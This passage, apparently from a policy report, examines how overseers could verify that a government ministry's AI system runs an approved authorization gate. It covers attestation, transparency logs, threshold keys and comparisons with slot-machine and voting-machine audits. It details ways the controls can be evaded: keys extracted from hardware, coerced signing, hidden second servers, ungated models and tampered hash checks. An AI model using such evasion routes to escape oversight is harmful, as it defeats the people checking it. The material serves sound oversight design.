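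Sharing also helps when a holder is away. If each of the three holders is unavailable 10 percent of the time, all three are available 72.9 percent of the time and exactly two are available 24.3 percent of the time, so approval is possible about 97 percent of the time.

| Rule | Chance of a false approval | Approval possible |
|---|---|---|
| One holder | 5% | 90% |
| Two of three | 0.7% | 97% |
| Three of three | 0.01% | 73% |
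| Three of five | 0.1% | 99% |

These figures are correct only if the holders fail independently. Suppose all three keep their shares in the same brand of device, and a flaw has a 2 percent chance of exposing all three shares. Each holder's overall risk can still be 5 percent, but the chance of a false approval rises to about 2.3 percent, three times the earlier figure. If two holders take orders from the same minister, one decision yields two signatures. The chance of a false approval is then 5 percent and approval is possible 90 percent of the time, the same as with a single holder.

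Giving the ministry one of the three shares as a compromise would protect against the ministry itself less well than having one outside holder. The ministry would need only one of the other two signatures, and if each of those holders has an independent 5 percent chance of being compromised, the chance that at least one is compromised is 9.75 percent. The 5 percent is made up, and someone who wants a false approval will go to the weakest holder rather than rely on chance. The overseers would do better to ask who appoints, pays and can prosecute each holder than to refine the percentages.

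### A public list of every approved build

Two holders could still approve a bad gate, by agreement or by mistake, and tell no one. Recording every approved build in a public, append-only transparency log makes this hard to hide. If verifiers accept only reference values that appear in the log, a secretly approved gate fails the check, and the detainees' expert can examine any gate that was logged.

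The log's operator could try to rewrite old entries, so logs use the same kind of hash tree used to check model weights. Suppose the log lists two builds with hashes 35 and 47. The toy hash function combines them into 55, and the court saves that number. The operator later adds two builds with hashes 61 and 20, which combine to 09. Combining 55 with 09 gives 77, the log's new published value. The court needs only the 09 to confirm that 77 extends the list it saw before. If the operator had replaced the 35 with the altered gate's 88, the published value would be 69 instead of 77, and the court would know that the history had changed.

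An operator could also keep two lists and show one to the court and the other to everyone else. Observers can detect this by comparing the latest values they have received. The invented country's official gazette could print the value every week, so the court, the parliamentary committee and the detainees' lawyers all check against the same number.

Apple's Private Cloud Compute, the best-known AI service of this kind, handles requests too demanding for an iPhone or Mac. *Private Cloud Compute*, the 2024 Apple post that introduced it, explains that a user's device encrypts each request so that only servers whose attested measurements match a release in a public log can read it. Apple could start a server with an unlisted build, but users' devices would not send it anything it could decrypt. In the ministry's case, the computers at the detention centres could likewise refuse orders from any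 server whose gate is not in the log.

Apple's *Security research on Private Cloud Compute* describes tools that let anyone check that the log is consistent, download the programs behind each release and run them on a Mac. Apple also published the code its devices use to enforce the rule, and offered up to $100,000 to anyone who found a way to run unattested code on the servers. However, Apple allows itself up to 90 days after a log entry to publish the software. If the invented ministry had that much time, a gate first used on 3 May might remain unreadable until 1 August, when the detainees could already have spent three months in custody. The log's rules should require the ministry to publish the software, or at least deliver it to the overseers, before first use.

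Dittmar, Stephan and colleagues (2026), in *Unlocking Apple's Private Cloud Compute*, studied the service from outside and found that Apple's devices follow the published protocol. However, Apple releases only part of the source code and outsiders can't reproduce the builds, so they have to work out what a listed program does from its machine code.

Dittmar and colleagues also found that the servers did not always behave as Apple's documents describe. Each request carries a token showing that the device may use the service and a second token meant for a single use. When they overwrote the signature on the first token with zeros, the server still answered. Apple's published source code contains a check of that signature, but it "currently does not seem to be activated". They could also use the single-use token between two and five times. Neither flaw let them in without a valid single-use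 token, so the practical harm was limited.

An authorization gate with an inactive signature check would not stop orders with invalid signatures. The study does not establish whether a setting turned the check off or whether the running code differs from the published code, and outsiders can't find out by rebuilding the program. An overseer would need a reproducible build and a measured settings file as well as the log. Sending the working server a test order with a bad signature would also have exposed the fault.

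Apple has since extended the service beyond its own buildings, and some requests now run on Google's servers, with NVIDIA and Intel processors and a Google security chip, according to Apple's *Expanding Private Cloud Compute* (June 2026). Apple's devices still accept only software that Apple has approved, and Apple promised to publish that software too. The protections were not all in place at the start, and Apple expected to complete them during a summer preview. The new version of Siri in iOS 27 sends its hardest questions to the service, and users can export a list of the requests their phone has sent, according to SlashGear's *How Much Of Your Personal Data Can iOS 27's New Siri Actually*.

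Apple makes the chips, signs the builds, keeps the log and writes the software on the phones that do the checking, so it holds all four powers on its own hardware. The log and outside researchers limit how far it could abuse those powers unnoticed. A ministry that adopted a similar log but kept all four powers would need more trust than Apple does, because Apple's customers can stop using the service.

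### The ministry has the machine

A protected environment keeps an administrator's software away from the gate, but it may not stop a person who has tools and time alone with the server. Each manufacturer publishes a threat model listing the attacks its product is meant to resist, and the makers of ordinary server chips exclude some or all physical attacks from theirs.

Research has shown that someone with physical access can compromise hardware attestation keys. AMD (2025) said in a 28 October notice that it planned no fix, because physical attacks are out of scope for SEV-SNP, its protected environment for virtual machines. Intel (2025) wrote that the same research did not change its earlier statement that such attacks are out of scope. Intel separately acknowledges that an attacker with direct access to the hardware can target what its SGX environment protects, including attestation keys.

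These exclusions are reasonable for the usual customer, who rents a server from a cloud company and worries about hackers and other tenants. In the invented country, however, the suspected party owns the building. If the ministry obtained the key from its own server, it could sign the approved value of 26 while running any gate it liked, and it could answer a fresh nonce as easily as the chip can. Help Net Security makes the same point about the Weight Custody Manifest, noting that a valid signature doesn't show whether it came from an authorized key or from one an attacker extracted from the hardware.

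The court's confidence should therefore depend on whom it suspects. Attestation is strong evidence that the gate is in force when the suspect is a careless engineer or an administrator working from a console, and most false assurances probably begin with people like these. It is much weaker evidence when the suspect is a minister who is prepared to bring in hardware specialists. Even then, the ministry would need more people and more preparation to fake an attestation than to file a false declaration, and any of those people might reveal the deception.

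Apple includes a skilled attacker with physical access in its threat model for Private Cloud Compute, and its precautions suggest what custody would involve. Apple photographs the components of each server in high resolution before sealing the case and activating a tamper switch. When the server reaches the data centre, several teams check it again against independent records while an outside observer watches. The server gets its certificate only after these checks. For the machines at Google, Apple keeps an append-only ledger of all the hardware. Where a compromised component could leak users' data, its attestation relies on at least two separate roots of trust from independent vendors, so one stolen or misused root key isn't enough to defeat it.

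Some of this again rests on testimony, because the quarterly reports Apple publishes on how it prepares and protects the servers contain a written assertion by management about whether the controls worked. The latest report on Apple's current list covers the period to 30 April 2026.

Another of Apple's defences would not work for the ministry. Apple hides which user sent a request and spreads requests over many servers, so an attacker who controls one server can't use it to target a particular person. The ministry may have a single gate server, and everyone knows whose orders pass through it.

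The overseers' technicians could still choose the server at random from several identical ones, photograph and seal it, and compare it with the photographs on later visits. The audit office could hold one of the two keys needed to open the server room. Requiring attestation reports from two chips by different makers would force an attacker to defeat both, though a ministry that controls the room could take its time attacking them.

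*Verifying International Agreements on AI* (Baker, Kulp and colleagues, 2025), a RAND working paper on how rival states could check each other's AI projects, says engineers still have to develop tamper-proof server enclosures and jointly secured computer clusters. It expects states to find ways around hardware checks until there has been substantial progress. It considers methods that rely on people, such as whistleblower programmes, currently closer to ready, although these depend on how many staff are involved and how loyal they are. A court checking its own country's ministry has an easier task than one state checking another, because it can protect a technician who reports being told to open the sealed server and can summon the others who were there.

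Alternatively, the gate could run in a building that the audit office controls, and the ministry could send its orders there. This removes the ministry's physical access but gives the audit office a machine it could tamper with or switch off.

### Revoked keys and new firmware

The expert's check for revoked certificates catches a stolen key only after the chip maker has learned of the theft. A hacker who sells a stolen key will eventually reveal the theft, but a ministry that has extracted the key from its own server has no reason to tell anyone.

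Revoking a key can also cast doubt on reports signed before the revocation. Suppose the manufacturer learns that the key of the ministry's server was stolen and revokes it in August, and the court has a report the expert collected on 4 May. She can prove when she received it, but the thief may have had the key by then. Unless someone can establish the date of the theft, the court should treat the May report as unconfirmed and look for other evidence. The manufacturer could also revoke a sound key, by mistake or under pressure from its own government, and an honest ministry would then fail its checks.

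Firmware updates can close the weakness that let an attacker in. AMD's *SEV Firmware Arbitrary Code Execution* describes a problem that required physical access and fell outside the company's threat model, but AMD still issued updates for several server processors, dated 2 December 2025. Beside each update AMD lists a "platform info bit", a flag in the platform data that accompanies an attestation report. The verifier can require this flag instead of relying on the ministry's word that it installed the update. On some chips an update also creates a new attestation key, so a thief who has only the old key can't produce acceptable reports, provided that the verifier rejects reports from the old firmware.

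The overseers therefore need a deadline for updates. If they allow 30 days and the ministry's network has no outside connection, somebody must carry in the new firmware and the matching reference values within that time. A strict deadline gives an attacker less time to use a published weakness, but it will sometimes fail a server that nobody has tampered with. For the physical attacks that AMD does not plan to fix, the overseers have no update to require and must rely on custody of the machine.

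### When the state can order the company to sign

An update is safe only if the company that signs it is free to refuse a bad one. A government may be able to legally compel a company in its jurisdiction to weaken its product, perhaps in secret.

The British government served Apple with an order under the Investigatory Powers Act, demanding access to users' encrypted iCloud data. Apple responded by withdrawing the encryption feature in the UK. The Home Office, Britain's interior ministry, long refused to confirm or deny that the order existed, although the press had already reported it. TechRadar's *'A victory for privacy:' UK forced to confirm Apple’s encryption backdoor order* reports that the Investigatory Powers Tribunal, which hears challenges to surveillance orders, has since required the government to confirm it. The judge accepted that some details could stay secret. The order remains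 in force, and a final hearing is expected in 2027.

That dispute is about stored data, but an American case involved signing a program. In February 2016 a federal magistrate judge in California ordered Apple to help the FBI get into a phone that one of the San Bernardino attackers had used. Apple would have had to write a weakened version of its operating system and sign it, since iPhones run only system software that Apple has signed. Apple fought the order, and the government dropped the request in March after another party unlocked the phone. No appeals court decided whether the order was lawful.

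If the invented country's interior ministry could get a similar order against the company that built the gate, the ministry would in effect control the company's share of the threshold signature. It would then need only one more holder, with the 9.75 percent risk worked out above. If the law allows it, the overseers could instead give that share to a body the ministry can't command, such as a university in another country.

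A transparency log makes a secret order harder to carry out. The order might force the company to sign the altered gate, but verifiers would reject it unless its hash was in the log, where anyone could see it and ask what it was for. A gag order could stop the company from answering but could not easily hide the entry.

Governments could also pressure the chip maker into issuing a false certificate. A program posing as a chip could then report the hash of an approved build, which would defeat the log as well. The invented ministry has no authority over a foreign manufacturer, but the manufacturer's own government does. AMD, Intel and NVIDIA are all American companies, so they are within reach of the executive that American overseers want to check. The suppliers Apple names for its Google-hosted servers may be independent businesses, but the same government can give orders to all of them.

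### Could outsiders obstruct an urgent operation?

An executive has a serious objection to giving people outside the chain of command keys to a military system. One of them might be asleep, ill, under foreign pressure or politically opposed when the country has to act within minutes. Under the two-of-three rule with the availability figures above, approval is impossible 2.8 percent of the time, and a general would not accept that failure rate for an air defence system. American officials have already treated a supplier's influence over its own model as a danger to military operations, and in September 2026 a divided appeals court let their exclusion of Claude stand.

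The objection succeeds against some designs. If the detention centres' computers refuse orders from a server whose gate is not in the log, whoever controls the log can stop orders. The same goes for a key broker that releases the model's weights only to an approved machine. Birkholz and colleagues list other uses that give a veto to whoever controls the check. Equipment such as a power grid can accept commands only from machines that pass attestation, and a watchdog timer can force a machine to restart if the timer stops receiving good attestation results.

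But attestation itself does not require this. In the ministry's case, the outside key holders approve only builds of the gate, which the ministry can plan weeks ahead. Orders need the signatures of two of three officials inside the executive. If every outside holder were unreachable for a week, the approved gate would keep working and only new versions would have to wait.

The ministry may need to make an urgent repair. With measured boot and no rule at the receiving end, it can install an unapproved build at once and the server will run it. From then on, the verifier will report that the server is not running an approved build, and the ministry will have to explain why. The overseers can verify what the server runs but cannot veto it. Baker and colleagues advise similar caution about verification tools that double as enforcement tools, and suggest requiring several parties to approve any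 enforcement action.

The executive could reply that even a report can do harm, since an adversary who learned that a command server had switched to an unapproved build on a certain night might guess that an operation was under way. The verifier could hold such results under seal inside the secure site and release them to the court or a cleared committee after a fixed delay, with a chain of hashes to guard against removal in the meantime. The ministry would still have to accept a release date it can't change.

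If overseers can verify the gate but can't block orders, they might discover a violation too late to protect the detainees. If the ministry ran the altered gate on 3 May, the court might find out the next morning, when thousands of people were already in custody. A legislature therefore has to decide for each type of action whether overseers can block it. An order to intercept a missile can't wait for an outsider, so the overseers should be able to check the gate but not stop the order. A mass-detention order already waits hours for a second official, so requiring detention centres to reject orders from unapproved gates would add little burden for the government beyond the risk of a false alarm. In case of a false alarm, the law could let a judge on call release the blocked order within the hour.

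The rule at the detention centres also has the advantage of applying to every machine that tries to send an order. If the overseers can only verify, they see only the servers they know about, and an official who wanted to leave no trace would send the order from another machine.

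## Second systems that have no gate

Suppose the expert in the invented country has checked the ministry's gate server every day for a year, and every report has passed. She knows what the server was running at each check, and she may be able to tell from the restart counter what it loaded in between. But the court wants to know whether any mass-detention order reached a detention centre without going through the gate. She can't tell from any number of these reports, because each one describes a machine that the ministry presented for checking. If somebody sent an order from another machine, the gate server's reports would look the same.

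Tax inspectors have the same problem with shops. The OECD's *Electronic Sales Suppression* (2013) mentions "having two tills" as an old way to hide income. An inspector could find the first till's records accurate and still not know what the shop earned.

The International Atomic Energy Agency (IAEA), which checks that countries don't divert nuclear material to weapons, reports findings about declared material separately from findings about all material. For 2024, it considered 137 states that had accepted both its full inspection agreement and an additional protocol giving it wider access. It concluded that all nuclear material remained in peaceful use in 75 of them. For 61 others, it could conclude this only about the material they had declared. An attestation report on the ministry's known server supports the narrower kind of finding.

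Baker and colleagues, writing about checks between rival states, also separate declared from undeclared computing. A checker has to confirm that the declared work happened as described and followed the rules. The checker also has to confirm that nobody used the known computers for anything else, and that there are no unknown computers. A violator will choose whichever violation is hardest to detect, so the scheme is roughly as good as its weakest part. If the overseers would expose an altered gate on the known server nine times in ten but find a hidden server only one time in twenty, the ministry would use a hidden server, and checking the known one twice as often would not help the overseers find it.

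### Five ways around the gate

A parallel deployment is a second AI system, outside the attested one, that can do the same work without the gate. The invented ministry could acquire one in at least five ways, some of them innocent.

An operator could run a copy of the same model on a second system that has no gate. For example, engineers might set up a backup server in another city in case of fire and put off installing the gate there.

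An agency could use a different model by subscribing to another vendor's service or by downloading an open-weight model, whose developer publishes the weights for anyone to use. It can end up doing so without meaning to evade anything. The Centers for Disease Control and Prevention, for example, was using the ordinary commercial Claude, not Claude Gov.

Engineers could also connect a test server to the live order channel for a trial and forget to disconnect it. Or the approved build could itself contain an emergency mode that releases orders on one signature, and the attestation would still pass.

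If a private contractor runs some of the detention centres, it could use its own AI to draw up lists of people to hold, and those lists would never go through the ministry's gate.

Finally, staff could carry out an ungated model's advice by hand. An aide could ask a chatbot for 600 names, copy them into an order and send it by courier, and no AI system would have issued the order.

The company that supplies a second model may be unable to tell the court how it was used. *Policy ideas to ensure responsible government deployment of AI*, an article from the research organisation Forethought, points out that government contracts often require zero data retention, so the supplier keeps no record of the requests.

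The legislature can deal with part of this by wording the law carefully. The invented country's law covers only orders that the ministry's AI system issues, so it misses the contractor and the aide. If the law instead required a gate receipt for every mass-detention order, whoever wrote it, the contractor's and the aide's orders would be unlawful without one. An official could still take advice from an ungated model, but two of the three officials would have to approve the result. The law should also count people across orders over a period such as a week, so that the aide could not split one large order into many small ones.

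### Making the detention centres check

A written rule still depends on somebody noticing a breach. The detention centres' computers could enforce it by refusing any order without a valid, unused gate receipt for that exact order. If receipts could be reused, the ministry could obtain one for a lawful order and present it again after a judge had released the detainees. Each order should name one centre, so that the ministry can't use the same receipt at two.

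This remedy applies whichever system wrote the order, so it covers a copied model, another vendor's model, a contractor's system and a test server. A test gate would need its own key, which the centres would not accept. If the overseers want to allow an emergency mode, the gate could mark its receipts "emergency", and the centres' computers could accept them and send a copy to the court.

But people can get around the computer. A centre's director can hold someone without registering them, and the police can take people to a barracks or a sports stadium that has no such computer. Many centres would also need a procedure for days when the network is down, and an official could use it by falsely claiming an outage. The centres' computers also belong to the ministry, so an administrator could remove the check. The overseers would have to attest those machines too, which for 20 centres means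 20 more servers to update and keep in custody.

The police-records database could apply a similar rule and answer queries only from machines that pass attestation. A second model would then get no new records, but somebody could have exported a copy before the rule took effect, and an order based on last month's copy could still put 600 people in custody.

Detention centres are few and stay in one place. The same check would be harder to put into drones or other weapons, because they move around and military commanders keep them secret. The Oxford Martin AI Governance Initiative's *Verification for International AI Governance* (2025) found that detailed rules on mobile AI devices in sensitive areas such as weapons face severe political challenges. By contrast, it estimated that states could verify rules on AI in data centres within a few years if they made a serious effort. The study is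 about agreements between states, but a legislature would face similar resistance from its own armed forces.

### Keeping the weights from a second machine

Unlocking the weights only on servers that run the approved gate works well against copying if nobody delivered an unencrypted copy earlier and the ministry does not control the key broker. The ministry could still use the same model through the developer's ordinary commercial service, unless the developer refuses such customers.

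The gate does nothing about other models. Ansari notes that checks run by the large commercial providers don't reach open-weight models, and that developers can now compress capable models to run on consumer hardware. Ansari also cites the argument that efficient open-weight models have made controlling AI through a few suppliers partly obsolete. How much this matters depends on the task. Withholding the best model might be a real obstacle to someone designing a weapon, but picking names from police files and filling in an order form don't require the best model. The invented ministry could probably do both with a model it downloaded for free.

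### Counting chips and workloads

Overseers could start by trying to account for everything a known data centre does. *Fingerprinting All AI Cluster I/O Without Mutually Trusted Processors* (2026) proposes a device at the data centre's boundary that hashes and timestamps all traffic in and out. If the checker later asks, the operator has to show that its declared work matches the recorded hashes. In the ministry's case, the device might have recorded a message to a detention centre at 11:52 p.m. on 3 May for which the gate has no receipt. The court could then demand the message and check it against the hash. This would expose a second program or a forgotten test server in the same building. The proposal does not cover undeclared computers elsewhere.

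In *How to Catch a GPU*, Koopmanschap and Barten (2026) examined how well outsiders could find those other computers. They measured size in H100-equivalents. One H100-equivalent is the computing power of one NVIDIA H100 chip. The first three rows of the table come from their analysis. The last row is an estimate for the invented ministry, whose 500 GB model would fit in the memory of eight H100s, at 80 GB each.

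| Size in H100-equivalents | Power use | What is visible from outside |
|---|---|---|
| 10,000 | 10 MW | Cooling towers or large chillers, unusual for a building of that size |
| 1,000 | 1 MW | Air-cooled chillers like those on a hospital or supermarket |
| 100 | 100 kW | A 12-metre container with ordinary air conditioning |
| 8 | About 8 kW | Nothing, since it is a single server in a room |

Satellite images are useful for the first row. An image-recognition program that Koopmanschap and Barten discuss found every data centre above 10 MW in its sample but missed all four smaller ones. Electricity records don't help much with smaller sites either. The ministry's second server would use about as much power as an electric shower, and even a 100 kW load looks like that of any mid-sized business, of which there are millions.

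Sales records reveal more than satellites do. Of roughly 20.2 million advanced AI chips in the world, the research group Epoch AI had traced 15.7 million to the companies that own them. Koopmanschap and Barten think researchers could trace much of the remainder, leaving about a million unaccounted for. That is useful for ruling out a giant secret data centre, but the ministry needs only eight chips for a second system. Koopmanschap and Barten write that if nobody can find hidden sites, a control regime "monitors only the compute that actors choose to show".

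Unlike a foreign inspector, a legislature could require its own agencies and their contractors to register every AI chip and its location. The audit office could then compare the register with purchase records and inspect the buildings. Koopmanschap and Barten point out that if officials track every new chip from the factory onward, they need to search for hidden ones only once, at the start. Their analysis excludes consumer graphics cards and ordinary processors, which would be hard to register and can run smaller models. A register would be most likely to catch a forgotten backup server, and a court could use it as evidence against an official who signed it and left a server out.

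### Matching detentions to receipts

A server is much easier to hide than 600 detained people, who need buses, beds and guards. The overseers can therefore start from the detentions and work backward. The court's expert draws a random sample of the detention orders that the centres carried out and asks the ministry for the receipt for each one. If a receipt is missing, either the order bypassed the gate or the record was lost.

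Suppose the law requires a receipt for every detention order, and 5 percent of orders bypassed the gate. Each order she draws then has a 95 percent chance of having gone through it. If she draws 59, the chance that all of them did is 0.95^59, or about 4.9 percent, so she has about a 95 percent chance of finding at least one missing receipt. The total number of orders hardly matters as long as it is much larger than 59. The rarer the bypass, the more orders she needs to draw.

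| Share of orders that bypassed the gate | Orders to check for a 95% chance of finding one |
|---|---|
| 20% | 14 |
| 10% | 29 |
| 5% | 59 |
| 1% | 299 |
| 0.1% | 2,995 |

Dividing 3 by the bypass rate gives nearly the same sample sizes. If all 59 sampled orders have receipts, the expert can tell the court that a bypass rate of 5 percent or more is unlikely. She can't say that no order bypassed the gate, because if one order in 1,000 did, her sample had only a 5.9 percent chance of including it.

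That one order could be the mass detention of 3 May. Mass-detention orders should be rare enough that she can check every one, but an ungated order might not be labelled as a mass detention. Sampling detainees instead of orders would help. If 6,000 people are in custody and a single ungated order put 600 of them there, a tenth of all detainees lack a valid receipt, and a random sample of 29 people has a 95 percent chance of including at least one of them, even if the order is one document among a thousand.

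Some mismatches will be innocent. If clerks misfile the receipts for 2 percent of lawful orders, a sample of 59 orders will contain about one of them on average. The expert has to trace each mismatch, and the ministry should have a fixed number of days to produce the missing receipt. The gate's chain of receipts would show whether that receipt was forged after the fact.

These odds depend on the list she samples from. Suppose the ministry keeps the detention register and leaves half of the ungated orders off it. Her chance of finding at least one ungated order in a sample of 59 falls from 95 to 78 percent. If the ministry leaves off nine in ten, it falls to 27 percent. If it leaves off all of them, she will find none however large her sample, and the gate will appear to cover every order.

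She therefore needs records from people who do not answer to the ministry and have their own reasons to be accurate. A private bus company bills for every journey, and a food supplier for every meal. Hospitals record the patients that guards bring in, courts record petitions for release, and families and lawyers list missing people. None of these records is complete, but a name that appears on a hospital's list and not in the detention register is enough to start an inquiry. She can also compare totals. If the food supplier delivered meals for 6,600 people and the register shows 6,000, somebody has to explain the difference.

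Tax officials have measured how inaccurate self-kept records can be. According to the OECD, Swedish authorities carried out about 2,000 audits of businesses such as restaurants and hairdressers between 2006 and 2010 and found that 20 to 40 percent of turnover was unreported. In Slovenia, inspectors who visited shops at the end of the trading day found recorded sales three times those of other days. The overseers could use the Slovenian method at a detention centre by sending observers to its gates on unannounced days. If the register shows far more admissions on those days than on others, somebody is probably leaving people off it when no observers are present.

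The method works for detentions because they leave traces outside the ministry. It would also work for benefit payments, deportations or demolished houses. It is much weaker for surveillance, since people may never know that an ungated model tracked them. The main records would be the database logs of who searched for what, which the ministry keeps.

### Following the money and asking the staff

Vendors and contractors expect to be paid, so spending records are a good way to find them. Baker and colleagues suggest checking whether an organisation's cash flows add up, and asking suppliers of data-centre equipment what they have sold. Forged documents could defeat an audit, but forgery is riskier where staff can report it. Forethought proposes an automated tracker of government procurement decisions, directives and emergency declarations, and systematic requests under freedom-of-information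 law. Journalists in the invented country could use such a tracker to notice that the ministry had bought a second AI subscription.

A second system may cost little. Baker and colleagues cite a price of $30,000 for an H100 chip, so eight would cost $240,000, which an interior ministry could easily record as office equipment. If the ministry rented computing instead, the cloud company would have a record, and Ansari describes proposals for cloud companies to check who their customers are and keep records for regulators. These proposals suit training a model better than using one, because training involves a few large customers with long jobs, while everyday use produces huge numbers of small requests, many of them sent by programs. If the ministry runs a free model on computers it already has, there would be no purchase to record.

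Staff might know about a system that leaves no invoice. Baker and colleagues count 287 people whom OpenAI credited with work on GPT-4, and 1,254 for Google's Gemini. Suppose, for illustration, that each person independently had a 2 percent chance of reporting a violation. The chance of at least one report would be above 99 percent with 287 people and 18 percent with ten, though a minister would choose ten loyal people instead of ten typical ones. Developing a leading model takes hundreds of people, but downloading one and connecting it to a police database might take three. Baker and colleagues accept that methods based on staff are unlikely to be reliable for small deployments, and they expect AI to reduce the number of staff needed even for large ones.

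The ministry's case has many more potential witnesses at the other end of the process. Guards, drivers and admissions clerks all see the detainees arrive, although they don't know whether the order had a receipt. Baker and colleagues propose letting employees see, in confidence, some of what their employer has told the checker. An admissions clerk could then look up whether the ministry gave the court a receipt for the order behind the bus outside. They also suggest regular in-person meetings between staff and the checkers. If every clerk has one twice a year, a clerk who reports something there does not stand out. Clerks would also need legal protection. Forethought wants to strengthen that protection in national security work so that whistleblowers can speak to Congress.

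### What carries over from checks between states

Baker and colleagues group their methods into six layers, each of which could in principle verify an agreement on its own. They designed the layers for AI projects that use thousands of chips for several months. The opponent they had in mind is a state whose chip designers, manufacturers and cloud companies might all help it cheat, which is different from the opponent a legislature faces when it checks its own government.

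| Layer | Between rival states | For a legislature at home |
|---|---|---|
| Security features inside AI chips | Chips record and sign what they ran, but the other side may have made the chips | Carries over for known machines if the overseers trust the chip maker |
| Devices that read traffic between chips | Both sides must approve the devices | Carries over, since a law can require the devices in government data centres |
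| Sensors for power use and similar signs | Show whether chips did much more work than declared | Mostly does not, because a small second system fits within the margin of error |
| Whistleblower programmes | Need the other state's cooperation | Carries over, with protection that the legislature can enact |
| Interviews of staff | Staff may have orders to lie | Carries over, with the power to summon witnesses and put them under oath |
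| National intelligence work | Works without the other side's consent | Does not, because the intelligence services usually answer to the executive |

Losing the last layer is serious because only that layer could find a hidden site without anybody's help. A parliament has no spies in its own interior ministry, and most people would not want it to have any. Journalists, auditors and the detainees' lawyers can do some of the same work, but they cannot intercept messages.

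A committee can summon witnesses and have them prosecuted if they lie, at least where prosecutors are independent of the minister, whereas a state that interviews a rival's engineers can do little if they lie. The committee can also question the cloud company, the bus company and the vendor separately. However, an executive that classifies the subject may be able to stop its staff from answering.

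Some of the unsolved research problems matter less domestically. For example, Baker and colleagues consider it unnecessary to check that a finished chip matches its published design if the checker trusts the designer. But nobody has a complete method for telling, from the data passing between chips, whether a data centre ran only the work it declared. Engineers would also have to redesign some of the equipment around the chips before a device could read all of that traffic. Baker and colleagues found that most of these problems were receiving little or no work in early 2025. They mention $4.1 million in grants in 2024 for one family of devices, and a further $2 million to $10 million that a funder announced for 2025.

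Most of this research would help overseers examine computers whose location they already know, but one proposal could also help them detect hidden ones. Engineers could build AI chips that slow down or stop unless they receive a signed permit at regular intervals. A chip in a hidden server would need permits like any other. Baker and colleagues describe a version in which the state being checked issues its own permits, from a small set of computers whose communications the checker can watch. In the invented country, the ministry could renew its own chips every month without asking anyone, and the audit office would see how many it had renewed. If the ministry had registered 64 chips and issued permits for 72, the audit office would know to look for another server. The chips on sale today don't work this way, so a ministry that kept eight of them would not need a permit.

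## How officials already check slot machines, voting machines and inspection equipment

Most of the people checking the invented ministry's gate would be clerks of the constitutional court, auditors and the parliamentary committee's staff, not engineers. Casino inspectors, county election staff and arms inspectors already do similar work on equipment owned or supplied by someone who could gain by tampering with it.

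### Slot machines

Regulators approve slot machine software before a casino may use it, because a machine that pays out slightly too little can cheat players for years before any of them could prove it. In the Nevada Revised Statutes, *NRS 463.305* (2020) lets the state discipline anyone who operates a gaming device, or a significantly modified version of one, without regulators' approval. The Gaming Control Board keeps the list of approved devices. The Nevada Revised Statutes (2022) also require the Board and independent laboratories to follow the same written inspection procedures.

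The Nevada Gaming Control Board (2026) charges the manufacturer for its inspectors' time and travel at a rate the Board sets, and it can also make the manufacturer pay for special equipment or an independent expert. If the company that built the ministry's gate paid the audit office in this way, the ministry could not slow the checks by cutting the auditors' budget.

The Nevada Gaming Commission's *Regulation 14* defines a machine's "control program" as any software or code that affects the result. The overseers could similarly define the gate as everything that affects whether an order goes out, including data files such as the approver list.

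Approving a slot machine's software does little good if the casino can replace it afterward. Gaming Laboratories International (GLI), a private test laboratory, hashes each compiled program it certifies. According to GLI (2023), a regulator can then hash the software in a machine on the casino floor and compare the two hashes.

Missouri's rule, *Mo. Code Regs. tit. 11 § 45-5.192*, specifies how a machine must allow this. The locked cabinet must contain a port that an inspector can reach without opening the separate compartment for the game's logic. On request, the machine must hash each storage device that holds critical programs within 20 minutes and without a restart. It must keep the results until the next request or until it loses power. Inspectors can also use outside tools that the state's gaming commission has approved.

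Missouri requires a keyed hash, in which the machine hashes the program together with a number called a key. If the inspector supplies a new key each time, the key works like a nonce, and the machine can't look up the result in a stored list. But the machine still computes the hash itself, so a rigged one could keep an untouched copy of the approved program, hash that copy whenever an inspector asked, and run another program for the players. Measured boot makes this trick harder on the ministry's server, because it records the program that loads. Ontario's regulator, the Alcohol and Gaming Commission of Ontario (AGCO), instead requires in *Self-Authentication of Gaming Software on the Server* that an independent device or independent software be able to check all the critical programs on a slot machine server.

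Some of the older methods are weak. The National Indian Gaming Commission's *System Verification* (2017), a set of training slides for tribal casino regulators, lists a checksum called CRC-16 alongside modern hashes. CRC-16 has only 65,536 possible values, so someone who altered a program could quickly use a computer to change a few unused bytes until the original checksum came back. An overseer should therefore ask which algorithm was used to establish a "match".

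AGCO's *Verification of Critical Game Software* requires a program that fails its own check to stop safely and notify the operator. The result must also go into an unalterable report that the regulator can read. The ministry's gate could also stop safely, by releasing no orders. But the operator here is the ministry, the party under suspicion, so notifying only the operator would not be enough. The overseers need their own copy of the report.

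GLI calls the process of checking a whole casino cumbersome. An inspector who checked 1,500 machines one after another, at Missouri's maximum of 20 minutes each, would need 500 hours. The ministry has only a few gate servers, so the audit office could check all of them every time.

The Nevada Gaming Control Board also requires a machine to resist forced entry and to keep evidence of any entry until somebody properly clears it or a new play begins. On the ministry's server, only the overseers should be able to clear that evidence. (Nevada's wording may change, since the Nevada Gaming Control Board's *Proposed Amendments to Technical Standards for Gaming Devices and Associated Equipment* (2026) would rewrite three of its standards and combine them into one.)

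Inspectors can cheat too. In the 1990s, Ronald Harris, who tested gaming software for the Nevada Gaming Control Board, used his inside access to rig slot machines. The audit office should therefore rotate the people who check the ministry's gate, and a second person should be able to repeat any check.

### Voting machines in Texas

American election officials can also check software by comparing hashes, but they have had more trouble with the method. The federal Election Assistance Commission (EAC) certifies voting systems after accredited laboratories have tested them. Watson pointed out in *ES&S 6100* (2020) that the EAC's voluntary guidelines say officials should compare the installed programs with hashes supplied by the laboratory, the EAC or a designated repository. The vendor provides the tool for this comparison. The journalist Kim Zetter reports in *Voting's Hash Problem* that the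 laboratories checked that vendors had submitted a tool but apparently not that it worked. The Government Accountability Office advised the EAC in 2008 to have these tools tested, and found four years later that the EAC had no plans to do so.

In January 2020, Texas state examiners Tom Watson and Brian Mechler examined a voting system from Election Systems & Software (ES&S), the country's largest vendor. They reviewed the check for the election management system, the computers on which a county designs ballots and adds up results. ES&S instructed the county to install the software, hash it immediately and use those "golden" hashes as the standard for every later check.

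This would show whether anything had changed since installation, but not whether the county had installed the certified software. If the invented ministry's overseers worked this way and the altered gate was already on the server, they would record 88 as the correct value, and every later check would pass. Watson called this a fundamental flaw and added that somebody could easily edit the checking program to print a bogus report.

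The check also produced too many mismatches for anyone to judge. Mechler (2020), in *Voting System Examination of Election Systems & Software EVS 6.1.0.0*, reported a list of more than 6,000 changed files. The vendor explained that the laptop had been through three other certification events since its golden hashes were made. Most of the files were logs and data, but Watson found at least 19 program files, which should never change. Mechler wrote that after a few elections, a county could hardly be confident that its system had passed. The ministry can avoid much of this problem by using the gate server only for the gate.

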